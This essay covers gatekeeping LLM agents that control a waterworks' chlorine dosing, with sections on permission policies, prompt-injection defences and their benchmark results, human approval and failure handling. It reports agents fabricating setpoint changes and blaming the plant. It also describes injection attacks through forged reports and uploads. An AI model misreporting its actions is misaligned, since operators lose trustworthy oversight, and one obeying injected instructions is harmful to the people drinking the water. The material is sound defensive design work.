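Agents must not be able to edit the log, and operators can't rely on an agent's own account in place of it. In at least four of the 14 runs, Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes they never made. One agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes and gave read-back values for four of them. It noticed twice that the setpoint hadn't moved, and both times it attributed this to a fault in the plant.

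In runs with GLM-5.2, between 24% and 68% of the agent's factual claims had no support in the information it had just received. The range was 4% to 19% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data at every turn. Even at 4%, an operator should use the gateway's log rather than the agent's account to find out what the agent did to the chlorine.

### Named operations instead of raw protocol access

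A tool that sends any command in the plant's own protocol would be less work to provide, but the agent would have to get every register number and scale right. A Modbus write contains little more than a device number, a register number and a value. If register 12 holds the chlorine setpoint and register 13 the low-chlorine alarm threshold, a one-digit error in the register number changes the alarm threshold instead of the setpoint. The scale is just as easy to get wrong. A value of 90 means 0.9 mg/L if the PLC stores hundredths, but 9.0 mg/L if it stores tenths.

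LLMs often misread raw PLC data. Before the live runs, Joo and Kim gave four models recorded data from the plant and measured how often each avoided the most plausible misreading. The models avoided it in about 6% of trials when they saw only PLC addresses and raw integers, and in about 60% when they had names and units. The test covered only reading and diagnosis, but an agent that misreads a register is unlikely to choose the right one to write to.

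Raw access also lets an agent overload the equipment. *PLCBench* (2026), a test of whether LLM agents can use access to a PLC to cause lasting physical effects, warns that rapid traffic can degrade communication with real controllers. Its rules limited agents to ten protocol operations a second and banned them from running their own write loops. In a plant, a gateway can enforce a far lower rate, because a chlorine setpoint doesn't need to change ten times a second.

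The gateway offers a few named operations, such as `read_residual` and `set_chlorine_setpoint`. Each has a fixed address, unit and set of limits. A `write_register` tool that accepts any address would effectively give the agent raw access.

Some engineering work doesn't fit into an operation with a number and a range. The assistant in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) helps engineers write PLC programs, and no simple limit can establish that a new program is safe. It separates the work into giving advice, showing code, compiling it and loading it onto the PLC, and an engineer has to confirm the loading. A plant owner could leave loading out of the agent's list of operations.

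A gateway makes an agent less flexible. Someone has to define and test each operation, and an agent that finds an unexpected fault may have no operation that would fix it. These are minor drawbacks at a waterworks with a handful of setpoints. At a refinery with thousands, the owner would probably start with the few changes that are useful and easy to limit.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a small authority that checks every request goes back to a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three conditions:

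1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used a Honeywell computer to show how systems failed to meet these conditions. Its hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check while the operating system was working on the program's behalf. This broke the second condition, that the check must always run. The operating system could not be relied on to do the checking instead, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

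At the waterworks, the first condition means the agent can't change the gateway's code, limits or log. The second fails if the agent has any other route to the PLC, such as a forgotten remote-access connection. The third is a reason to keep the nine steps separate from dashboards, plug-ins and anything else a vendor might bundle with them.

An LLM should not decide which requests the gateway allows, because nobody can test it completely and a prompt injection might fool both it and the agent making the request. ASD's ACSC suggests deploying a second agent to check new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. This could be a useful extra check, since the second agent might catch a strange request that meets every numerical limit, but its approval should never override a refusal by the fixed rules.

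Named operations also have a precedent in Anderson's work. He thought that even the insecure computers of 1972 could safely run a system for looking up data if users had only the lookup functions and couldn't write their own programs. He warned that this depended on trusting whoever built the underlying system, because they could have left a hidden way in. A plant owner takes the same risk with the gateway's supplier.

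### Decision and enforcement points

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* divides this authority into two parts. A policy decision point decides whether to grant access, and a policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which instructs the enforcement point. At the waterworks, the gateway makes its first decision in the DMZ in steps 3 and 4 and enforces it inside the plant in steps 6 to 8.

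NIST compares the arrangement to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area. The checkpoint can't apply further rules to people beyond it, so NIST wants that area to be as small as possible and the enforcement point close to what it protects. This favours putting the final checks beside the SCADA server. If they ran only in the DMZ, anything that could imitate the gateway's messages on the way into the plant would face no further check.

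Under NIST's model, a requester gets access for a session, and the enforcement point then connects it to the resource. The waterworks gateway is stricter because it decides on each command separately and never connects the agent to SCADA.

NIST describes placing one gateway in front of a group of older systems that can't work with gateways of their own. That suits a plant with old PLCs, but NIST cautions that such a gateway may not be able to protect each system individually.

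### Which tasks can tolerate the delay

The gateway's calculations take milliseconds. The model is usually slower. Lilienthal and Hong measured 1.70 seconds, most of which the model spent interpreting one result before making the next call. The part of the gateway inside the plant might collect approved changes every five seconds, and an operator may take up to ten minutes to approve one.

Chlorine dosing can tolerate this delay because a change takes half an hour to reach the analyser anyway. Heating and drying air are slow too. In Joo and Kim's successful runs, the dew point entered its target band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command, and the room temperature took about an hour. Scheduling pumps to fill a reservoir overnight or choosing when to clean a filter leaves even more time.

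Fast control loops should stay with PLCs and other conventional controllers. Suppose the pressure in a pipe rises by 1 bar a second after a valve closes, and the pipe can withstand another 1.5 bar. An agent that needed 1.7 seconds to respond would be too late even if the gateway added no delay. Conventional controllers should also handle turbine speed, motor current and emergency shutdowns. An owner can compare the longest delay through the gateway, including approval, with the time the process takes to leave its safe range.

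If a request for a new chlorine setpoint is late, the PLC keeps dosing to the last setpoint it received. The agent still has to plan ahead because the limits slow its changes. Going from 0.8 to 1.2 mg/L takes four steps and at least an hour, so an agent preparing for rain at 18:00 has to make its first change by 17:00.

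## Permission policies and human approval

The gateway's decision to allow a request, refuse it or ask an operator should depend on more than the agent's identity. An operator at the waterworks is allowed to change alarm thresholds that the agent must never change, and some commands that both are allowed to use shouldn't be used in a task such as summarising a report.

### The intersection rule

A gateway should allow a request only if the person, the agent and the task each have permission for it in the current state of the plant. In set notation, the effective permission is

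$$E(s) = P(s) \cap A(s) \cap T(s)$$

where $s$ is the state of the plant, and $P$, $A$ and $T$ are the commands open to the person, the agent and the task. Suppose an operator asks the agent to prepare for a storm while the chlorine setpoint is 0.8 mg/L and the analyser is working. The permissions below are invented.

| | Chlorine setpoint | Low-chlorine alarm threshold | Second river pump |
|---|---|---|---|
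| Operator | 0.5 to 1.5 mg/L | May change | May start |
| Agent | 0.7 to 1.2 mg/L | No access | May start |
| Storm task | 0.8 to 1.5 mg/L | May change | No access |
| Effective permission | 0.8 to 1.2 mg/L | No access | No access |

The gateway's limits on step size and hourly change still apply, so the agent can't jump from 0.8 to 1.2 in one request. If the analyser fails, the owner's rules can remove setpoint changes from all three sets until a technician repairs it. A scheduled check at 3 a.m. doesn't run on a person's behalf, so it gets no write permission.

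*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies the same rule when one agent passes work to another. At each handover, the receiving agent keeps only the permissions that its own role and the previous agent's scope both include, while prohibitions accumulate. If the dosing agent asks a second agent to interpret the weather forecast, the second agent can't gain access that the dosing agent lacks.

The rule keeps the gateway from becoming a confused deputy. Suppose an operator asks the agent to summarise a contractor's report that contains a false instruction to lower the setpoint to 0.7, and the model produces the tool call. The operator and the agent are both allowed to set 0.7, so a gateway that checked only their permissions would make the change on behalf of a contractor who has no right to it. But the summary task permits only reading, so the intersection contains no setpoint changes and the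 gateway refuses the call.

As with the choice of token, an ordinary program has to set the task, because a manipulated model could choose a broader one. Even then, if the operator starts a storm task and a forged report recommends 1.2 mg/L, the gateway allows the request because it falls inside the intersection. The gateway cannot detect that the number came from an outsider.

Actions that are safe to permit separately can also be dangerous together. An engineer might have good reasons to lower the low-chlorine alarm threshold on one day and the chlorine setpoint on another, but together the changes would hide a falling chlorine residual. Muruaga's system keeps a history of each session and blocks combinations that the owner has prohibited. The history resets when a new session starts, so an attacker could make the two changes in separate sessions. A plant's gateway should instead keep a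 history for the equipment that continues across sessions.

### A readable rule

*Progent* (2025) is a system for restricting what agents can do with their tools. In it, Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write each rule in four parts: whether it allows or forbids, the name of the tool, conditions on the values in the request, and a fallback for calls the rule blocks. A plant owner could extend the conditions to cover the person, the task and the equipment:

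```text
allow set_chlorine_setpoint
  when person.role = "operator" and person.on_shift = yes
   and agent.name = "dosing-agent"
   and task.type = "storm-preparation"
   and plant.analyser = "working"
   and request.value is between 0.80 and 1.20 mg/L
otherwise refuse with "Outside the limits for storm preparation"
```

Someone who understands chlorination but can't program could check this rule. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. It also applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules, so the supervisor could stop all setpoint changes during maintenance by adding one "forbid" rule, without editing the others. Owners can also use a general-purpose policy language such as Cedar, which developers already use for cloud software.

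A readable rule can still differ from what its author meant. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. One attack succeeded because a check was weaker than the policy clause it came from, and the agent created a calendar event for the attacker. Another agent e-mailed a user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy did not forbid this.

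### Fixed, generated and data-tracking policies

A fixed policy suits a waterworks with a handful of setpoints, because engineers can write and test every rule, but it suits an office assistant less well. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis et al., 2026) gives the example of an address that some users legitimately want to e-mail and that attackers also use as a target. A policy that permits the address lets the attack succeed, while one that omits it blocks the legitimate e-mail.

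Progent tries to solve this by having an LLM write a policy for each task:

1. The LLM reads the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text, and writes the initial policy.
2. An ordinary program checks each tool call against the policy.
3. When a tool returns new information, the LLM may propose a revised policy.
4. A solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a call that the revised policy allows and the old one doesn't.
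5. If no such call exists, the revision takes effect. If one exists, the revision needs approval.

If the current policy permits setpoints from 0.8 to 1.2, a revision to 0.8–1.0 takes effect at once because it only removes permissions. A revision to 0.8–1.5 would allow new setpoints, such as 1.3, so it has to wait for human approval. A forged report might persuade the LLM to propose the wider range, but the LLM can't put it into effect.

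Progent also lets an owner set fixed rules that take precedence over the generated ones. A plant should use this arrangement, with engineers setting the outer limits by hand and the LLM able only to narrow them.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tracks where each piece of data came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its two models. A privileged LLM sees only the user's request and writes a plan, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains takes the form of a Python program. A quarantined LLM reads the untrusted material but has no tools. If the operator asked for a setpoint based on a contractor's storm plan, the program might be:

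```python
report = read_report("storm-plan")
value = quarantined_llm("Find the recommended setpoint", report)
set_chlorine_setpoint(value)
```

An instruction hidden in the report can't add a fourth line to the program, because the privileged LLM wrote the program without seeing the report. The report can still influence `value`, so CaMeL's interpreter, which runs the program, labels the number as coming from the contractor and checks the policy before making the last call. The owner could require operator approval for any setpoint with that label, which would close the gap in the intersection rule.

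The labels have to come from software that the agent can't influence. Sequeira and colleagues' system relies partly on the agent's own reports of where it got each value. The system checks those reports against the source text, but the researchers acknowledge that this only reduces the dependence on the agent and doesn't eliminate it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually compare these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks. Its four groups of tasks cover banking, Slack messages, travel booking, and a workspace with e-mail, calendars and files. The attacker hides instructions in data that the agent's tools return. Researchers count how often the attack succeeds and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes.

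With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. Citing Progent's revised results, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) report in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* that Progent lowered task completion from 79.4% to 76.3% when there was no attack. Under attack, Progent raised task completion from 54.0% to 61.3%. The initial policy alone cut attack success to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything untrusted.

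CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in its original evaluation and completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. When Sequeira and colleagues tested it on a combination of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of tasks. Progent blocked 88.4% of attacks and completed 93.7% of tasks, and took 4.3 seconds per run compared with CaMeL's 26.6. Sequeira and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but CaMeL's low completion rate is plausible because it has to plan before it knows what the data contains.

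On runs held back from the fitting of its rules, their own system blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs. Its apparent lead over Progent on both measures is based on higher figures, 94.3% and 95.1%, which they measured on the same runs they had used to fit the rules.

Other designs that track data also prevent agents from completing many tasks. *SPA* (2026) reports that adding such checks eliminated the last four successful attacks in 949 runs but reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. Tasks typically failed because a check rejected untrusted data as an input to a more trusted tool. A strict waterworks policy could similarly stop the agent from using an outside weather forecast to choose a setpoint. The owner might accept the forecast as a reason to raise chlorine slightly but never to lower it.

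The choice of tracking rules greatly affects how many tasks an agent completes. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a GPT-4o agent completed 33.2% of tasks under rules from an earlier system called FIDES and 62.5% under another set. With AgentDojo's own tool filter, in which an LLM selects the tools a task needs and the agent loses the rest, the agent completed 83.7%. But in *The Same Zero* (2026), which used a DeepSeek model on the banking tasks, the same filter cut completion from 86.6% to 25.0%. An owner can't assume that a defence will reduce task completion by the same amount with a different model.

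Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the run to test the defence without any resistance from the model. Theft of data or money succeeded in 75% to 100% of undefended runs, depending on the task group, and in none of the defended runs. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for unauthorised changes. In separate runs, the defence lowered the agent's task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when the experiment simulated a person approving some requests.

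This is a useful test for a plant because it doesn't depend on the model spotting the attack. But in another of Muruaga's tests, on the InjecAgent benchmark, the system blocked every data theft while letting through 60.4% of attacks that did direct harm, mostly through a single action within the agent's permissions. Entering a harmful chlorine setpoint is that kind of action, so the waterworks still needs limits on the values the agent can set.

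A gateway may prevent fewer attacks on newer models. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two 2026 models resisted every attack in a small banking test without any defence. When there was no attack, adding a gateway that permitted payments only to known payees reduced task completion from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment. The test covered only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks and one kind of attack, so it can't show that those models are safe.

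| Defence and source | Attack success, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent (Shi and colleagues; tasks from Singh and Srinivasa) | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% | GPT-4o |
| Data tracking in *SPA* | 0.4% → 0% | 53.0% → 29.0% | The comparison already used SPA's planner |
| Gate in *The Same Zero* | 4.3% → 0.5% | 86.6% → 79.7% | Banking only |
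| Known payees in *aiAuthZ* | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% | Banking only, 20 pairs |

The benchmark's scores can also miss harm. AgentDojo recorded no successful attacks against NOMOS on the banking tasks, yet some injected instructions diverted payments to payees the user already knew. A similar failure in a plant would be a setpoint that is within the permitted range but wrong for that day's water.

AgentDojo has no pumps or PLCs, so none of these percentages predicts how a policy would perform at a waterworks. The closest industrial evidence is Joo and Kim's trial on air-drying equipment, which tested fixed limits. A plant has fewer operations than an office, which should make its policies easier to write. Wrongly refusing a request also often does less harm there, because the PLC keeps running at the last setpoint, but allowing a harmful command can affect people's health.

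### Which requests need approval

Approval is for requests that the rules permit but that a person should still judge. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The example waterworks could divide its requests like this:

- The gateway carries out increases up to 1.0 mg/L automatically, provided that the value comes from plant data.
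- An operator must approve any reduction, any value above 1.0, and any value taken from an outside document.
- The agent can't request changes to alarm thresholds or PLC code, so no operator can approve one by mistake.

Muruaga instead calculates an impact score from three numbers between 0 and 1, for how irreversible an action is, how much it affects and how sensitive the data is. Actions above a threshold need approval. In a plant, this formula can give a dangerous action a lower score than a less dangerous one. Suppose all three numbers count equally and the threshold is 0.6. Cutting the chlorine dose might score 1 for irreversibility, 0.7 for reach and 0 for data sensitivity, an average of 0.57, so it would go ahead without approval. E-mailing a confidential contract might score 1, 0.2 and 1, an average of 0.73, so it would need approval. A plant should replace data sensitivity with danger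 to people, or list the commands that need approval.

ASD's ACSC suggests requiring approval from several agents for moderate-risk actions, and from a person as well for high-stakes ones. Agents built on the same model might all accept the same forged report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What the approver must see

An operator can judge a request only with the relevant facts in view. The gateway might show this screen when the agent asks to reduce the dose:

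```text
REQUEST r-4480                         Expires 14:10
Chlorine setpoint:   now 0.80, requested 0.70 mg/L
Residual x time:     now 24, predicted 21 (minimum 15)
Analyser:            0.79 mg/L at 14:00
Source of value:     contractor's report, page 3
Task:                dose review, started by operator-17
If refused:          setpoint stays at 0.80
Agent's explanation (unverified):
  "Lower dose is sufficient after pipe cleaning."
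```

The gateway produces everything the operator sees except the agent's explanation, using the request, its own records and live readings. If the agent wrote the only description, a prompt injection could control both the command and what the operator read about it. For example, the model might request 0.7 and describe the change as a routine calibration. A model's description can also be wrong without an injection. In Joo and Kim's trial, agents reported setpoint changes they had never made.

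The explanation is still worth showing because it may reveal a misunderstanding. For example, the operator might know that nobody has cleaned the pipes. But the explanation belongs at the bottom, clearly labelled, where it is less likely to influence how the operator reads the figures.

An approval must apply only to the request the operator saw. Muruaga uses an approval token that works once and contains a fingerprint of the exact action, its values and the session. If the agent changes a value from 0.70 to 0.60 after the operator approves, the fingerprint no longer matches.

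Singh and Srinivasa show that an attack can succeed when a check covers only part of a request. Their agent had permission to upload a report to a particular service, and an injected instruction added a secret to the upload. The software checked the destination but not the contents, so it delivered the secret. A stricter rule that required the exact approved text blocked both attacks in a 12-run experiment, but it also rejected two harmless uploads because their formatting differed. After Singh and Srinivasa standardised the formatting, both harmless uploads succeeded and the attacks still failed. A plant gateway should similarly convert 0.7 and 0.70 to the same number before it calculates the fingerprint.

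### How carefully people check

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure doesn't show how many of those approvals were mistakes, since most requests may have been harmless. An operator who read every request carefully could approve 93%, but so could one who refused 7% at random and let through about 93% of the harmful requests.

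An owner can tell the two apart by occasionally sending the operator a harmful test request that the gateway will never carry out. The share of these requests that the operator refuses measures protection better than the approval rate does.

Experiments suggest that human approvers will make mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of one's own checks. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. Many also followed wrong advice from the aid when accurate instruments contradicted it.

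Plant operators have more experience than students in a simulator, but they may still be prone to automation bias. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, found this bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

The AI experiments provide little evidence of how reliable human approval is, because they mostly assume an ideal approver. Attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero when a person reviewed Progent's initial policies and every expansion. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never, for example, allow payments to just anyone. Their automatic setting, which accepted every expansion, had already reduced attack success to 1.0%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the rules, and a plant should likewise rely on approval only for what its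 rules can't decide.

### How many requests an operator can handle

Control rooms already have norms for how often equipment may interrupt an operator. Two widely used references are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator. ISA-18.2 sets the maximum manageable rate at about two alarms in ten minutes and treats more than ten in ten minutes as an alarm flood.

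These norms cover alarms, and an approval request may take longer to assess. They still give an owner a rough upper limit on requests, because the same person has to attend to both. If the waterworks agent runs every ten minutes and asks for approval each time, it generates 144 requests a day, which uses up the whole acceptable rate before the plant raises any alarms.

The policy largely determines how many requests an operator must review. One gate in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reduced attacks on AgentDojo only by stopping 78% of the agent's proposed tool calls. If the waterworks referred 78% of its 144 daily requests, an operator would get about 112. In Progent's tests, only 6% of policy revisions needed approval. A 6% rate at the waterworks would mean about nine requests a day, though revisions aren't the same as requests.

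Averages also understate the load on operators during the worst hours. The agent has the most to propose during a storm, when pumps also trip and water quality alarms sound. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI add to operators' mental load, distract them and can lead to further errors. During an alarm flood, the gateway should refuse requests that need approval instead of queuing them. It should never approve a request because nobody answered in time.

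### The EU AI Act's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act (2024) will make human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI, which includes safety components in the management and operation of water, gas, heating and electricity supply. Article 14 requires suppliers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

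A dosing agent doesn't automatically fall under these rules. In the Act's 2024 text, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. An agent that writes maintenance summaries probably doesn't qualify. An agent that can reduce a town's chlorine dose is much more likely to qualify, although its supplier might argue that the gateway and the PLC's limits prevent a failure from causing harm.

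Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It doesn't require a person to approve every command, so automatic small increases could be compatible with it. An approve button would be weak evidence of effective oversight if the operator had no time to read the requests.

The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law that entered into force in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the critical-infrastructure category and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

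## Protection when the gateway fails or is compromised

The strongest objection to a gateway is that it gathers the credentials for many devices in one place and adds a component that can fail. Suppose a plant has five agents, each with passwords for 80 different points. An attacker who breaks into one agent's server can change 80 points. If the owner moves all the passwords behind one gateway, the gateway should be harder to break into, because it accepts only typed requests while the agents read text from strangers. But an attacker who does break into it can change all 400 points.

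The owner needs a plan for when the gateway stops working, approves a command it should have refused, or comes under an intruder's control.

### When the gateway is unavailable

A gateway failure shouldn't stop the plant, because the PLC keeps dosing to the last setpoint it received. Suppose the waterworks agent raises the chlorine setpoint from 0.8 to 0.9 mg/L before a storm, and the gateway then fails. The PLC keeps dosing to 0.9 mg/L. The town loses only the extra margin from any further increase the agent would have made, and an operator can make that increase in SCADA.

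*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of work. Agents propose how a plant should recover from a fault, while conventional controllers keep running the process. A separate validator checks each proposal. If it rejects one, the agent receives the reason and tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, an engineered fallback takes over. The tutorial includes two simulated plants but no performance figures, so it doesn't show how often a plant would need the fallback.

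Keeping the last command in force is dangerous if someone has to reverse it later. Suppose an agent opens a valve to fill a reservoir and plans to close it after an hour. If the gateway fails before then, the valve stays open and the reservoir overflows. The gateway should send such a command with a time limit that the PLC enforces, so that the valve closes after an hour unless a new command arrives. A float switch that closes the valve when the reservoir is full protects against a fault in the timer.

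CISA and ASD's ACSC want every AI-enabled process to have a way to return to traditional automation or manual control. They advise owners to set thresholds for switching back, such as a minimum standard for the AI's output, and to include the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and incident procedures. Staff also need to stay in practice with manual control, so the waterworks could switch the agent off one day a month and have operators choose the setpoints themselves.

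Operators need access that works without the gateway, because even a gateway that is up 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Their access shouldn't depend on the vault either, so the vault shouldn't hold the only copy of an operator's password.

### Emergency access for people

An operator's normal login can fail too, for example when the server that checks passwords is down. Many organisations keep an emergency account, often called a break-glass account, which works without the login server, the gateway or the vault. The waterworks could keep the account's password in a sealed envelope in a locked cabinet and restrict the account to one computer in the control room. SCADA would sound an alarm whenever someone used the account. Afterwards the supervisor would review the changes and set a new password.

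Agents must have no way to use this access. The gateway should not offer an operation for it, and the password should not be in any file that an agent can read. The login can also require a physical act, such as touching a hardware key plugged into the computer. No agent should run on that computer or control it remotely, because the agent could then use a session that a person had opened.

An attacker might cause an outage to make operators use the emergency account, or use a manipulated agent to report a false emergency. Operators should confirm the problem on the plant's own instruments before using that account. The PLC's limits on setpoints should still apply to it, but a stop button wired directly to the pump should work whatever the software is doing.

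### When the gateway approves a harmful command

A gateway can approve a harmful command because an engineer set the wrong limit, an instrument gave a false reading, or the gateway lacked a fact it needed. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, studied missing facts with commands that are safe in one state of a machine and unsafe in another. For example, "Switch the heater on" is acceptable when a mixing tank is at 40 °C but not at 92 °C. A check that receives only the text of the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

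They built 15 such pairs and tested them on four LLMs, all small by current standards. Without the machine's state, no model reliably distinguished the cases, even when it had the safety rules. Given the text alone, one model allowed every command and another refused every command. With the state included, the best model answered both halves correctly in 13 pairs, and the worst in none. An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15 right, but Taukoor and colleagues had used the same rules to define the correct answers, so this shows only that the inputs contained enough information to decide. They didn't test any of this on equipment. A larger model might use the state better, but no model can reliably compensate for a missing reading.

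A plant owner can use the same method to inspect a gateway. For each operation, an engineer looks for two plant states in which the gateway should respond differently, and confirms that the gateway receives the reading that distinguishes them. This won't reveal a wrong limit or a faulty sensor. To catch those, the plant needs a second check, written by different people and using a different instrument.

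### When an intruder controls the gateway

An intruder who controls the gateway can skip its checks and send any command its credentials permit. Least privilege therefore applies to the gateway too. If its SCADA account can change only the chlorine setpoint, the intruder can't use that account to silence alarms or load new code onto the PLC.

**Separate gateways.** A plant with 400 points could divide them equally among four gateways, one for each area, so that a break-in at one gateway reaches only 100 points. The vault must then give each gateway only the passwords for its own area. The benefit disappears if one administrator's account controls all four gateways, or if they all run software with the same flaw.

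**Split administration.** No single account should be able to change every protection. At the waterworks, a process engineer could propose the gateway's limits and a supervisor could approve them. An IT contractor could maintain the server, and a controls engineer could program the PLC from an account that doesn't work on the gateway. An intruder with the contractor's login might replace the gateway's software, but couldn't loosen the limits in the PLC. A waterworks with two employees can't divide the roles this way, but it could have an outside firm program the PLC.

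**Hardware-held keys.** A hardware security module stores a cryptographic key and uses it internally, without releasing it. An intruder who controls the gateway can have the module sign messages but can't copy the key for later use. The module can't protect the SCADA password this way, because the gateway has to send the password itself to log in. An intruder could copy it at that moment, so the owner has to change the device passwords after a break-in.

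Operators can also sign each approval with a key held in a small hardware device. The part of the gateway inside the plant can then verify the signature, which an intruder in the DMZ can't forge. The intruder could still show the operator a request for 0.9 mg/L while sending the device a request for 0.5 mg/L to sign, so the device should display the value on its own screen.

**Logs the gateway can't alter.** The gateway can send each log entry to a separate server that accepts new entries but doesn't let the gateway change or delete old ones. An intruder who controls the gateway could still send false entries or none at all. The owner can check for this by comparing the log with the plant's historian. If the historian shows that the chlorine setpoint fell from 1.0 to 0.5 at 03:12, and neither the gateway's log nor SCADA's record of operator actions has a matching command, the owner has good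 reason to suspect an intrusion. The comparison is useful only if the gateway's administrators can't edit the historian.

### Limits in the PLC and the equipment

These measures make a compromise less likely or less damaging, but some harmful commands may still reach the plant. The next limit is in the PLC, whose program can reject any chlorine setpoint outside 0.5 to 1.5 mg/L, even if the command comes with a valid password. The limits should be fixed in the program. If they are in registers that SCADA can write to, an intruder can change the limits and then the setpoint.

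In the *PLCBench* tests, which connected real PLCs to simulated processes, protective logic of this kind restrained extreme values but still allowed harmful states just short of the point where it acted. It also missed dangerous combinations of individually acceptable values. Similarly, the PLC at the waterworks accepts a setpoint of 0.5, but a district whose pipes consume 0.7 mg/L would then receive no chlorine. *PLCBench* recommends that, where the consequences justify it, independent safety mechanisms not rely on values exposed through the same writable interface.

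Many PLCs have a physical key switch. When the switch is set to "run", the PLC typically rejects new program code from the network, and an engineer has to turn the key to "program" before loading any. The switch usually doesn't stop setpoint changes, because normal operation depends on them. It also gives no protection if the engineer forgets to turn the key back to "run".

A local/remote selector is a switch on the equipment's panel. When the dosing pump is set to "local", an operator runs it with buttons on the panel, and commands from the network have no effect. This protection is strongest when the switch physically disconnects the remote signal. On some equipment, software only reads the switch's position, so altered software could still accept remote commands. Switching to local also stops the PLC from adjusting the dose, so someone has to stay and monitor the chlorine.

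Mechanical devices need no software. A spring holds a pressure relief valve closed until the pressure pushes it open, and no command can change the spring's force. The valve can still corrode or stick, so owners have to test it.

The capacity of a pump is another physical limit. At a flow of 50 cubic metres an hour, the dosing pump's maximum of 120 grams of chlorine an hour adds 2.4 mg/L. If the river water consumes 0.5 mg/L, the residual can't exceed 1.9 mg/L, even if someone enters a setpoint of 12. At a flow of 20 cubic metres an hour, however, the same pump can add 6 mg/L and leave 5.5 mg/L, above WHO's ceiling of 5. A small pump also doesn't prevent underdosing.

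### The Simplex design

Fixed limits check one value at a time, but the monitor in the Simplex design tracks the whole process. It switches control from a complex controller to a simple one before the process becomes unsafe. Because engineers verify the monitor and the simple controller, they don't have to verify the complex one.

Sha (2008) explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two programs that sort a list. One is fast, but nobody has been able to prove it correct. The other is slow but proven correct. The fast program runs first, under a check that lets it rearrange items but not add, change or delete any. If its result is in order and on time, the system uses it. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list, so the answer is always correct, however badly the fast program behaves.

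Nobody can always determine whether a control command is correct in this sense, so the monitor checks whether the simple controller could still recover the process after the command. If it might not be able to, the monitor rejects the command. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 introduction to such designs, describes an even simpler backup in an aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system, a preset roll and pull.

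At the waterworks, the agent would be the complex controller, and the PLC with a fixed setpoint of 1.0 mg/L would be the simple one. If an intruder in the gateway kept switching the setpoint between 0.8 and 1.5, the monitor could detect the swings and return the setpoint to 1.0. Because of the half-hour delay, underdosed water would already be in the contact tank by the time the analyser gave a low reading, and a higher setpoint wouldn't correct it. The monitor therefore has to predict the effect of the current dose and switch to the fixed setpoint early.

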